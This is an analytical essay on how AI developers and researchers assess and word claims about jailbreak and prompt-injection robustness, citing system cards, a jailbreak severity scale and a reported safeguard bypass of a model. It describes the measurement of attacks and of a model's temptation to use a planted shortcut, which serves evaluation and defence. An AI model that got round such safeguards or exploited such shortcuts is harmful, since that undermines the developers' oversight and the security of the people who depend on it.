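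Minimax-trained image classifiers come closest to the cryptographic case, because the limit on the attacker is exact and researchers have had years to attack the same published models. The 2017 model of Mądry and colleagues lost only three percentage points of accuracy between its early tests and AutoAttack. That is good evidence for its reported 44% accuracy under attack, but a model that misclassifies more than half of the images under attack is still far less reliable than a usable cipher.

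### Three standards of evidence

Rando and colleagues doubt that researchers can yet measure the security of language models well enough to make strong claims. They wrote in 2025 that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but that worst-case security had barely improved. They want researchers to say whether they are demonstrating a real vulnerability or studying a well-defined problem. For well-defined problems, they suggest artificial limits, such as confining jailbreaks to a fixed-length prefix. Researchers could then test and compare claims about these restricted attacks, though a real attacker would ignore the limit. Rando and colleagues reply that if the field can't solve the well-defined problems, it has little hope of solving the vaguer ones.

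Others prefer to make limited claims about how much an attack costs. Shi and colleagues write that nobody can claim a model is truly robust, because nobody can list all possible attacks. They expect most defences to make attacks harder and more expensive, but not impossible. Anthropic took the same view with Fable 5, aiming to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to produce.

The US government seems to have applied a stricter standard. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released the model on June 9. On June 12 the government restricted foreign nationals' access, after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed the safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic couldn't check nationality, so it suspended access for everyone until July 1. Anthropic argued that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that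 recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt new releases across the industry.

Anthropic has since published a draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks in cybersecurity, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily they can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can obtain it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, and a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets 0 whatever its other scores. In one example, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been severe then but scores 0 now because every scanner detects the flaw.

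This scale is sensible for deciding how urgently to respond, but it measures harm more than robustness. A safeguard that anyone could bypass in a minute would still score 0 if the bypass revealed only common knowledge. Anthropic also stands to benefit from a scale that treats narrow jailbreaks as minor.

Cost claims are also weak because only the first attacker has to pay for the discovery. If a jailbreak costs $50,000 to find and a thousand people use it, the cost is $50 per person. A cost estimate also goes out of date as attackers get better tools. Rando and colleagues add that companies raise costs with systems that outsiders cannot test rigorously, because the systems are layered and partly secret.

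A third group accepts only proof, arguing that nothing else ends the cycle of defences and attacks. This standard is workable for an image classifier with a fixed limit on pixel changes. Under the same standard, developers of a language model could claim little beyond protection from a few narrow kinds of attack, and they would still have to decide whether to release the model. It seems reasonable to base that decision partly on evidence of how difficult attacks are, and to use the word "robust" only for a stated set of attacks that developers have either ruled out by proof or let outsiders test for years.

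### How developers word their claims

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls Astra "our most robust frontier model to date" across its static and multi-turn jailbreak tests. The claim is checkable and names the tests, but it compares Astra only with OpenAI's earlier models, which may have been easy to break. In another post, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but a refusal rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts an attacker gets.

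The system card is better on this point. In the multi-turn tests, Astra counts as having resisted a budget of $n$ attempts only if all $n$ fail, which is the right measure against an attacker who needs only one success. The attackers in these tests also played no part in training.

For injections planted in outside content, OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts on average. If attempts were independent and equally likely to work, an attacker would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in about 330 attempts. OpenAI also reports results from a Gray Swan benchmark, in which attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. But this was a static evaluation, using attacks from contests held earlier in the year, and attacks designed for Astra could do better.

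OpenAI's most careful statement in the card is about a test with no outside attacker. OpenAI planted a tempting shortcut in some very hard hacking challenges, and Astra never tried to use it. OpenAI warns that "a zero observed attack rate here does not establish" that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere, and explains how narrow the test was. Claims about robustness to attackers would benefit from similar caveats.

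Anthropic's main claim for Fable 5 was that "no testers have yet been able to find a universal jailbreak". This is a good example to follow because the company defined "universal jailbreak", named the main groups of testers, gave their total hours and predicted that someone would probably succeed eventually. By its account, the Amazon bypass was narrow, so the claim remained true. But the total hours don't show how much each group contributed or what it could see.

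After the bypass, Anthropic trained a new classifier and reported that it blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, applied that figure only to the technique that had prompted the controls. Treating it as a general success rate would be badly misleading, because an attacker can switch to another technique.

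Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model has a shorter summary: "We have not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1." On the company's draft scale, "critical" is the highest of five levels, so the sentence could still be true if Anthropic had found a jailbreak one level below. The summary also gives no measure of effort, which readers have to look for in the card's sections on testing.

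### Model wordings

The figures in these examples are invented. For a heuristic defence, such as a filter against prompt injection, developers could write:

> In October, six outside testers spent 400 hours attacking version 2 of the filter. They knew its design, saw its scores and could make 2,000 queries in each of 100 scenarios, but they did not succeed in any. The same team had broken four of five similar filters. We know of no successful attack on this version, but we cannot show that none exists, and a better search may find one.

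This wording avoids both "robust" and "below 3%". The percentage would apply only to that team's methods, in scenarios like the ones it tested.

For a minimax-trained image classifier:

> The model classifies 85% of 1,000 test images correctly when nobody attacks it. If an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8/255, the best attacks that we and outside researchers have tried reduce this to 55%. The attackers had the weights and full details of the training. Accuracy under the worst allowed attack is at most 55% on these images and may be lower. We make no claim about larger changes, rotations or other alterations.

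The words "at most" are important, since a phrase like "achieves 55% robust accuracy" presents an upper limit as if it were a measurement.

For a certified classifier, developers should give both ends of the range:

> On 400 of 1,000 test images, our verifier proved that the model gives the correct answer and that no change of up to 8/255 per pixel value can alter it. Attacks within the same limit leave the model wrong on 450. We do not know whether such a change could make the model wrong on the other 150, so robust accuracy on these images is between 40% and 55%. The proofs apply to the published weights and the arithmetic described in the technical notes, and each new image needs its own proof.

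If the certificates come from randomised smoothing, the developers should also state the confidence level and how often the system abstains.
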